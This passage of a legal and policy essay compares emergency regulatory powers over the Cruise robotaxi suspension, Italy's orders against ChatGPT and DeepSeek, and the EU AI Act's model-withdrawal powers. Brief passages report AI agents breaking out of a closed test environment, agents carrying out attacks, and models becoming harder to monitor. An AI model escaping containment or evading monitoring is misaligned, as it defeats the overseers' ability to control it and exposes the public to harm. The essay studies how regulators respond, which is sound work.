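Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators, though it heard second-hand that a Cruise employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. This finding warrants caution because Cruise and General Motors were both the firm's clients, and the investigators did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash.

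### The order of 24 October

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds for the order. The DMV suspended the deployment permit, which covered cars in public service, on the grounds that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the permit for testing without a driver on the grounds that Cruise had created an unreasonable risk to the public and that safety required an immediate suspension. Cruise could still test its cars with a human driver on board.

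The DMV was wise not to rely on misrepresentation alone. If Cruise had proved that it played the full video on 3 October, the misrepresentation claim would have become much weaker, but the DMV would still have had safety grounds for the suspension because the video showed a car driving with a person underneath it.

*Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the California Code of Regulations, normally required the DMV to give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. But the DMV could suspend one immediately for any of six reasons, including the two it used against Cruise. It only had to determine for itself that the cars were unsafe, and the rule did not specify how likely an injury had to be.

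Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days. The company could therefore have had a hearing by 19 November, but its cars would have stayed off the road in the meantime. The California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit* required the company to "show cause why the suspension should not be continued". The DMV's director, or an employee the director had chosen, would have heard the case.

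The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problems. The DMV sent a list of questions that required the company to explain the root cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and say why it had not shared complete data at first. These questions were much more specific than an order to "make the cars safe", but they didn't specify what answers would be good enough.

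The DMV issued the order 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full video. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the DMV's director that morning in what he called a "Hail Mary", and his staff asked for one more day of discussion. The DMV emailed the order at 10:28 a.m. and announced it at the same time.

### Other regulators and the end of the robotaxis

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, also suspended Cruise's permits, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). In December 2023, it ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information. Cruise offered $75,000, then agreed to pay the maximum of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of 15 days.

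The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, opened an investigation on 16 October. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide about ten days later, and on 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. It had already written a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision. The agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Including the $500,000 Cruise agreed to pay in the criminal case, the three penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors could easily afford that, but the suspension stopped Cruise's main business in California.

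Cruise never regained its driverless permits. In December 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension was therefore not the only reason for the decision, but more than a year without driverless service in California must have made both problems worse.

A suspension can end differently. In 2021, the DMV withdrew Pony.ai's driverless permit after one of the company's cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records that Pony.ai was allowed back on the road by late 2022, with a safety driver.

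### Steps between a warning and a suspension

The DMV had been worried about Cruise before the collision. In August 2023, the company's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke the permits, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that let it impose such limits itself. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out several steps.

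| Step | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees a car break a traffic law | The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |
| Information notice | The DMV wants to know about an incident or a possible risk | The company must answer, and sooner if the danger may be imminent |
| Restriction | A problem does not require a full suspension | Fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person on board |
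| Suspension or revocation | The DMV finds one of the listed grounds | The affected cars stop driving themselves on public streets |

The DMV must usually give 30 days' notice before a restriction or suspension, but it can still act immediately in some cases, such as an "imminent hazard". This ground has replaced the old one, a finding that the cars were not safe. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur before the DMV can finish investigating.

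This definition is clearer than the old one but may be too strict. Suppose a software fault seriously injures someone once every 10 million miles, and the fleet will drive 1 million miles during the investigation. The chance of another serious injury is about 10%, and a company could argue that this is not a substantial likelihood. The DMV could still have suspended Cruise immediately under the new rules, because misrepresenting safety information remains a separate ground for suspension. As with injunctions, a sliding scale that reflected the size of the harm would suit AI models better.

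The new rules also help companies in two ways. A company no longer has to show cause at the hearing, and the DMV "shall" lift a suspension once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

### When the hearing can wait

A permit holder has a property interest in keeping the permit, so due process applies. The Supreme Court has used the *Mathews* factors to decide when an agency may suspend first and hold the hearing later.

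In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing authorities suspended a harness-racing trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court accepted that they could do this before a hearing, because the state had an important interest in honest racing and an expert's test was reliable enough for a temporary decision. But Barchi won because New York law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he might have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

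In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had suspended a bank president after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. The law allowed the agency up to 90 days after he requested a hearing to issue a decision. The Court unanimously upheld the suspension because the public needed confidence in its banks and the grand jury, which was independent of the agency, had already found probable cause. To judge whether a delay is too long, the Court considered the harm to the person waiting, the government's reason for the delay, and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

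The order against Cruise's deployment permit would probably have passed these tests. Road safety is at least as important as honest racing, a video is good evidence of what a car did, and the rules guaranteed a hearing within 21 days of a request. The order against the testing permit was more vulnerable because the California Code of Regulations' *Demand for Hearing* gave a company 60 days to demand a hearing but did not itself set a deadline for the DMV to hold one.

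An agency that suspended a frontier model would need similarly reliable evidence. Ideally, an independent laboratory would have found that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer's own tests would have shown the same. An official's general worry would be much weaker evidence. The law could then guarantee the developer a hearing within, say, 14 days and a decision within another 14. A model may be out of date in a few months, so the 90 days in *Mallen* could use up much of its commercial life.

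### A licence for a general-purpose model

A driverless car permit is useful partly because it is specific. The DMV approves a type of car for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, which make up the car's "operational design domain". A company needs new approval to add an area or raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A licence for a general-purpose model would need terms that similarly limit how the model can be used and define which changes require new approval.

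| | Driverless car | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency approves | A make and model of car with its driving system | A particular version of the model |
| Permitted use | Roads, speeds, weather and hours | Groups of users, functions and tools, such as access to the internet |
| Evidence before approval | At least 50,000 test miles for most cars, and a safety case | Tests for listed dangerous abilities, and a safety case |
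| Changes that need approval | New areas, higher speeds, new types of car | Further training, weaker safeguards, new tools |
| Evidence after approval | Crashes, stalled cars and miles driven | Escapes, serious misuse and ways around the safeguards |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Test miles alone could not show this, even for a car. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about one death every 80 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test is far too short to show that a driverless car is less deadly than they are. Regulators learn much of what they know from cars already in service.

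Regulators would learn less from watching an AI model in service than from watching a driverless car. A crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, and the DMV can calculate crashes per mile. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack will try to hide it, and the number of conversations is a poor measure of the risk, since one conversation about a pathogen may matter more than a million about cooking. An agency licensing AI models would have to rely more on tests before release, and could start by licensing a model for a small group of vetted users.

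Permitted uses are also harder to define for an AI model than for Cruise's cars, which had one job. A model that writes software for a hospital can also write software for attacking one. The licence could forbid particular functions, but users may find ways around the safeguards. Limits on who can use the model and which tools it can operate would be easier to enforce, because the developer controls both.

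A licence for AI models should cover some testing as well as deployment. California requires permits to test driverless cars on public roads but not on private tracks, because a car on a track endangers few outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment, the equivalent of a private track, so developers would need a separate permit to test agents with dangerous hacking skills.

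Suspension would work only while the developer controlled the model. Cruise could take its whole fleet off the road, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies. The agency would therefore need stronger evidence of safety before allowing publication than before allowing access through the developer's own servers.

### Who has to prove what

When a state sues to stop a model, it has to show that the model is dangerous or that the developer is breaking the law. Under the licensing that some members of Congress have proposed, the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough. California regulates driverless cars this way. The DMV approves a car only if the company's testing convinces it that the car "does not pose an unreasonable risk".

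The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. If experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe and nobody can tell who is right, a plaintiff seeking an injunction will probably lose and the model will stay available. A licensing agency could refuse to license the model until the developer produced better evidence.

A licence also gives the developer a reason to hand over that evidence. California's attorney general complains that his subpoenas to OpenAI produced little, but Cruise could not regain its permits without explaining the crash and giving the DMV everything it had given federal investigators.

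The main drawback is that a cautious agency may keep safe and useful models off the market. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can never fully prove that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. If the agency demanded certainty, it could never approve anything. The law would have to specify how much testing is enough and set a deadline for the decision. Smaller developers would also find the process harder to afford.

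An agency can also be too lenient. The DMV had approved Cruise's cars before the collision, and regulators can grow close to the companies they supervise. After the tense meeting on 16 October, a Cruise executive told colleagues that a highway patrol official had said, "I am still your advocate".

The First Amendment may limit how far a licence can shift the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. It held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected speech. If a model's answers are speech, a developer could argue that the same rule applies, at least to a licence that depends on the content of a chatbot's answers.

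## Italy's emergency orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy does not license chatbots, but its data protection authority, the Garante, can order a company to stop handling people's personal data, and a chatbot can hardly answer anyone without doing that. The Garante used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and needed no judge's approval for either order. OpenAI blocked Italian users the day after the first order, while DeepSeek left its website open.

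### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The article does not specify how likely or serious the harm must be.

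*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the four findings on which Stanzione acted. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, pointed out that Stanzione had limited the use of data but had not blocked the service. The newspaper Il Foglio (2023) thought he had in practice put ChatGPT off limits in Italy, and OpenAI evidently agreed.

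Stanzione signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent for the Garante's four-member board to meet. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. He did not hear from OpenAI first, although the GDPR's preamble says that authorities should hear from a company before acting against it. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quotes, objected that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency. His criticism is fair, since ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months and the breach was ten days old, and it is hard to see why the board could not have met by video.

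Italy's data protection authority met OpenAI's executives by video on 5 April, six days after the order. OpenAI then asked in writing for the order to be lifted, but the authority's board ratified it on 8 April. The company got a quick hearing, though from the same authority that had acted against it. It could have challenged the order in an ordinary court, but it negotiated instead.

### Conditions for coming back

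On 11 April, the board agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met seven conditions, with a deadline of 30 April. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, and show it to Italian users before they signed up or when they first returned;
- let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
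- let people have false information about themselves corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask Italian users their age and turn away anyone who said they were under 18.

OpenAI had longer to meet two further conditions, running an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submitting a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

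ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave people in the EU a form for keeping their data out of training. The Garante's conditions were much clearer than the questions California's DMV sent to Cruise, because OpenAI could tell when it had met them. They were also fairly easy to meet, since a ten-year-old could pass the first age check by lying.

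### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, and had not run the campaign required in 2023. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

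A Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU base in one country answers mainly to that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge held that the Garante should have passed the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

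Italy could still block ChatGPT again in an emergency after the judgment. Article 66 of the GDPR allows any national authority to take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. Italy would need Ireland's data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board to keep the block in place after that.

### DeepSeek's refusal

On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. Stanzione said the companies had 20 days to reply, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store*. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

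The Garante called this "entirely unsatisfactory" in its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January, it ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. This time the full board made the order, so it did not need ratifying.

DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, had a chance to answer questions before the order, but it never had a chance to answer the accusations. The board declared that the companies had broken the GDPR and imposed a "definitive" limit while its investigation was only beginning. It set no conditions for lifting the limit, although the companies could infer some from the violations it listed, such as having no representative in the EU and a privacy policy only in English. The board seems to have worked in a hurry, since Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) refers to a privacy policy dated 5 December 2025, more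 than ten months after the order.

According to the order, DeepSeek's app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but its website still worked and existing users could log in. Longo later reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the problem but had no legal power to make providers block the site. Italian law lets officials order such blocks for pirated football streams and illegal betting, but not for privacy violations.

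Disobeying the Garante can be a crime in Italy, but that is a weak threat to companies with no office there. Because DeepSeek had no EU base, the Garante did not have to hand the case to Ireland, but it also could not make the companies obey. Cross-Border Data Forum describes the ban as continuing.

### Measured effects of the ChatGPT ban

Economists could study the 2023 ban as a natural experiment, because Italians suddenly lost ChatGPT while people in neighbouring countries kept it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) contains the best-known result, which is that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. The paper measured output narrowly, as the chance that a developer would publish a release (a finished version of some software) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The fall appeared only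 among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity did not change significantly.

A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then covered a much longer period and reached a different conclusion.

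| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four during it | Eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after |
| Overall output | No significant change, though users resolved fewer reported problems | Down 6.4% during the ban |
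| Less experienced users | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days | Lost the most output |

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because they could not spot its mistakes or because it had distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues reply that a few days is too short to judge software work. I find the longer study more convincing about the harm from a month-long ban, although 16 weeks also leaves more time for other events that could make Italy differ from its neighbours.

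Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. Developers shared 9.6% more knowledge after ChatGPT returned than in the weeks before the ban, but this result is harder to interpret. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so access alone cannot explain the rise.

The ban seems to have affected finance too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian analysts published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises another paper by the same team, which found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. That is a very large effect for a four-week ban on one chatbot, so investors may have feared that Italy would restrict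 AI more widely.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the increase in Google searches about VPNs by comparing Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, searches rose by 52.2 points on 3 April, the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 20.6 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9.4%, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed. These figures don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT, but they suggest that the studies of programmers underestimate the effect of losing it completely.

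A block that most people respect is a success for a privacy regulator because it protects most people's data. It would be much less useful against a model that helps people make weapons. A would-be attacker has a strong reason to spend ten minutes installing a VPN, and one person getting around the block may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Using a privacy power against a dangerous model

The Garante made no finding about catastrophic risk in either case. It had not tested whether ChatGPT or DeepSeek could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, and it had no reason to under privacy law. False information about a person can violate the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, but that rule doesn't cover instructions for making a nerve agent, because they contain no personal data.

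If a laboratory had told Stanzione in March 2023 that ChatGPT could guide a novice through making a pathogen, he could still have blocked it over its privacy notice and lack of age checks. But OpenAI could have met his conditions within a month, as it did, and brought the model back with the same ability.

The block would also have left Italians other ways to use the companies' technology. The 2023 order concerned ChatGPT, so Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, so an Italian company can run them on its own servers without sending anyone's data to China. That removes one of the Garante's main objections to DeepSeek, but it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

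Even so, regulators have a good case for using a power meant for another purpose when no better one exists. The Garante could act in days, while a legislature might need years to create a new power. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the 2023 ban with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks, even though the fine did not last. In a real emergency, a month's delay could give the developer time to repair its safeguards or the government time to find a more suitable law.

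The case against such orders is that officials will look for the violations they have the power to punish. A harmless chatbot with a poor privacy notice may be easier to block than a dangerous one with an excellent notice. In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), the economist Jeremy Bertomeu complains that the Garante banned ChatGPT without consulting the people affected or weighing costs and benefits. Consultation would have been too slow in an emergency, but an authority can at least estimate a block's costs before imposing it. A privacy regulator is poorly placed to weigh those costs against the risk of a pandemic.

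Using a power granted for another purpose also makes the hearing less useful. European courts can annul an official act if its real purpose is not the one the law granted the power for. An official who is worried about pathogens therefore has a reason to talk only about privacy. The developer then answers the privacy complaint, and nobody examines the evidence about pathogens, where the developer's experts might have shown that the official was wrong.

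I think an authority can justify using a power meant for another purpose if the violation is real, the order is short-lived and the authority is open about its other concerns, but it should not have to do this repeatedly. The EU has since given the European Commission a power designed for general-purpose models, while the US government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

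## The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can act against a general-purpose AI model because the model itself is dangerous, whereas Italy's privacy regulator could act against a chatbot only over its use of personal data. The Commission gained this power under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 and exercises it mostly through its AI Office. The Act lets a developer release a model without a licence or other approval, but the Commission can then investigate the model and, in an extreme case, ask the developer to withdraw it from the EU.

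The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) gives harm to democratic processes and public security as examples, and the Act's definition also covers harm to public health and safety. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

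### From an alert to a withdrawal

The European Commission publishes the main provisions online as *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

| Step | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The Act's scientific panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk group | The panel sends the AI Office a report with its reasons |
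| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check whether the developer is complying | The developer must answer by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The developer's information is not enough to check compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office or independent experts test the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission finds them "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for risk reduction | The Commission asks the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

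The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission, and its role is purely advisory.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as a sequence designed to escalate. The Act requires that order in only two places. The AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only after the developer's information has proved inadequate, and the Commission may ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation. The Commission can begin without an alert, and it can investigate a systemic risk without first asking the developer for documents.

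*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and servers, and any access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called such access "clearly disproportionate" in its comments on the draft and warned that switching off logs would weaken security. The concern about logs is reasonable, because a thief could also benefit if they were off, and the final text allows switching them off only as far as the evaluation requires. But evaluators need more than the public version of a model, and a developer that could watch the tests could prepare for the next ones.

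### A lower threshold for withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without meeting that condition, as long as doing so is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires stronger evidence to request a better filter than to request the model's removal from the market.

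This may be sensible, because if a developer refuses to let anyone evaluate its model, the Commission can never meet the condition for risk reduction, and withdrawal may be the only measure left. In other cases, the EU courts would probably close most of the gap, because EU law requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves their aim. Withdrawal is not "necessary" if a stronger filter would work, so the Commission would have to show both that the risk is serious and that nothing milder would deal with it.

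Neither phrase requires the harm to be likely. A concern is "substantiated" if good evidence supports it, and good tests could support a concern about a one-in-twenty chance of mass deaths. A plaintiff with the same evidence might fail the US Supreme Court's test in *Winter*.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. Oddly, this power doesn't extend to Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer neglects those duties, the Commission has to fine it or use one of the other measures in Article 93.

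The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but the definitions can be applied to models fairly easily. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall returns or disables what customers already have. For a model on the developer's own servers, both mean cutting off European users. Neither removes copies of published weights that others already hold.

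### Why a request is binding

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to "request" measures, but these requests are effectively orders because a developer can be fined for ignoring them. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists intentional or negligent failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 as a ground for a fine. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Recital 169* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, confirms that this is intended by including failure to comply with a requested measure among the infringements that deserve a fine.

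The same cap applies to withholding information or refusing access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower cap for these failures, but Article 101 does not contain one.)

A fine may not be enough to make a developer obey. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and one of its models earns €8 billion a year in the EU. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion, or about 55 days of the model's EU revenue. The Commission could make another request and impose another fine, though the company would argue that it was being punished twice for the same refusal. In competition cases, the Commission can impose penalties that grow with each day of disobedience, but Article 101 does not provide for them. The procedural regulation mentions such "periodic penalty payments" when it sets time limits, but it cannot add a penalty to the Act.

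The Commission also has no power under these articles to switch a model off or make internet providers block it. National courts will enforce an unpaid fine, but that helps only if the company has money or property within their reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have too much European business to ignore the Commission for long. A company like DeepSeek, which told Italy that EU privacy law did not apply to it, might refuse to pay. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but a company willing to defy a withdrawal would probably ignore that rule too.

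### Urgent orders

The procedural regulation adds a faster route. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs two things:

- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a violation before a full investigation.

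This order is the nearest the EU comes to a temporary injunction, and the Commission can issue it without a judge. In the earlier example, a chief executive decides to release a model the next morning that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. An employee could report the plan through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The developer's own tests would be good evidence that it had failed to reduce a systemic risk, so the Commission could forbid the release. But the Commission might struggle to adopt a formal decision overnight, and the order would protect Europeans only from European users of the model. The developer could still release the model in the United States, and a pathogen made there could reach Europe.

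CCIA Europe objected that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power. The AI Act let the Commission write rules on how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings, and a ban on releasing a model is neither. The objection is serious because a court can annul an implementing regulation that goes beyond the law it implements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only describes how to do so urgently. The final text kept the power, and the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

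A developer that disobeyed an urgent order could also argue that Article 101 does not allow a fine. That article covers ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", and an interim order under the regulation may not count as one. The Commission could avoid this problem by also citing Article 93 in the order.

### Hearings and commitments

CCIA Europe also complained that the draft gave developers no right to be heard before an interim measure. This objection is weaker, because the Act provides that right elsewhere. Article 94 of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*) gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, a 2019 law on product safety. The authority must state its exact reasons and tell the company how to challenge the measure. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency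 it can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The draft proposed 14 days, and CCIA Europe asked for four weeks. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may see some of the confidential ones. Its main reply cannot exceed 50 pages.

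The Commission investigates the developer, hears its defence and decides the case, so the developer gets an independent hearing only in court.

Most cases will probably end before the Commission orders a withdrawal. At each stage, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue", a formal negotiation with the developer about what it has done and what it might change. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation without an official finding that it broke the rules.

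Binding commitments could be very useful for promises that developers have already made in public. For example, if OpenAI's promise to let four outside evaluators monitor its tests became a binding commitment, the Commission could reopen the case after a breach. The risk is that the AI Office accepts vague promises because negotiating is easier than fighting the developer.

### Suspending a measure in court

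A developer normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The Act's preamble makes every Commission decision under it reviewable. The EU courts look at an act's legal effects, and a request that exposes a company to a fine of 3% of its turnover clearly has some, though the Commission might argue that a mere "request" is not a decision. The court has wider power over the fines themselves, which Article 101 lets it cancel, reduce or increase.

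Suing does not suspend the measure. The developer has to ask the court's president for a suspension and show three things:

1. its case has some merit at first sight;
2. it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment;
3. its interest in a suspension outweighs the public's interest in keeping the measure in force.

In a US court, the plaintiff must show irreparable harm to stop the model, whereas in the EU courts the developer must show it to keep the model available. The developer will find that difficult, because EU judges usually treat lost money as reparable unless the loss threatens the company's survival. A small company with one model might meet that test, but Google would not. Lost market share is a better argument for a large developer, if it can show that it could never win its customers back.

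Microsoft's experience suggests how long a court challenge to a Commission order takes. In March 2004, the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer Windows without a built-in media player and to share technical information with rivals. The court's president refused to suspend the order that December, and the full judgment came in September 2007. The Commission had agreed not to enforce the order while the request for suspension was pending, so Microsoft gained several months even though the request failed. With a dangerous model, the Commission should not agree to wait. The president can also suspend a measure provisionally before hearing the Commission, so the Commission's lawyers would need their evidence ready on the first day.

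### The first four months

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission described technical compliance dialogues, the AI Office's informal discussions with developers, as "a first tool of choice". It said it would use its formal powers where these dialogues were not sufficient.

The Commission took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers what it called a "simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered how they prevent model theft, work with outside evaluators and monitor how their models are used. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports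 that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission does not appear to have used its evaluation power to arrange these tests.

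OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the attacks by their agents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

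*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would not stop any model, because proceedings lead to a fine. It might also end the Commission's ability to issue urgent orders, which the regulation provides for only "before opening proceedings", but the Commission would still have its powers under Article 93.

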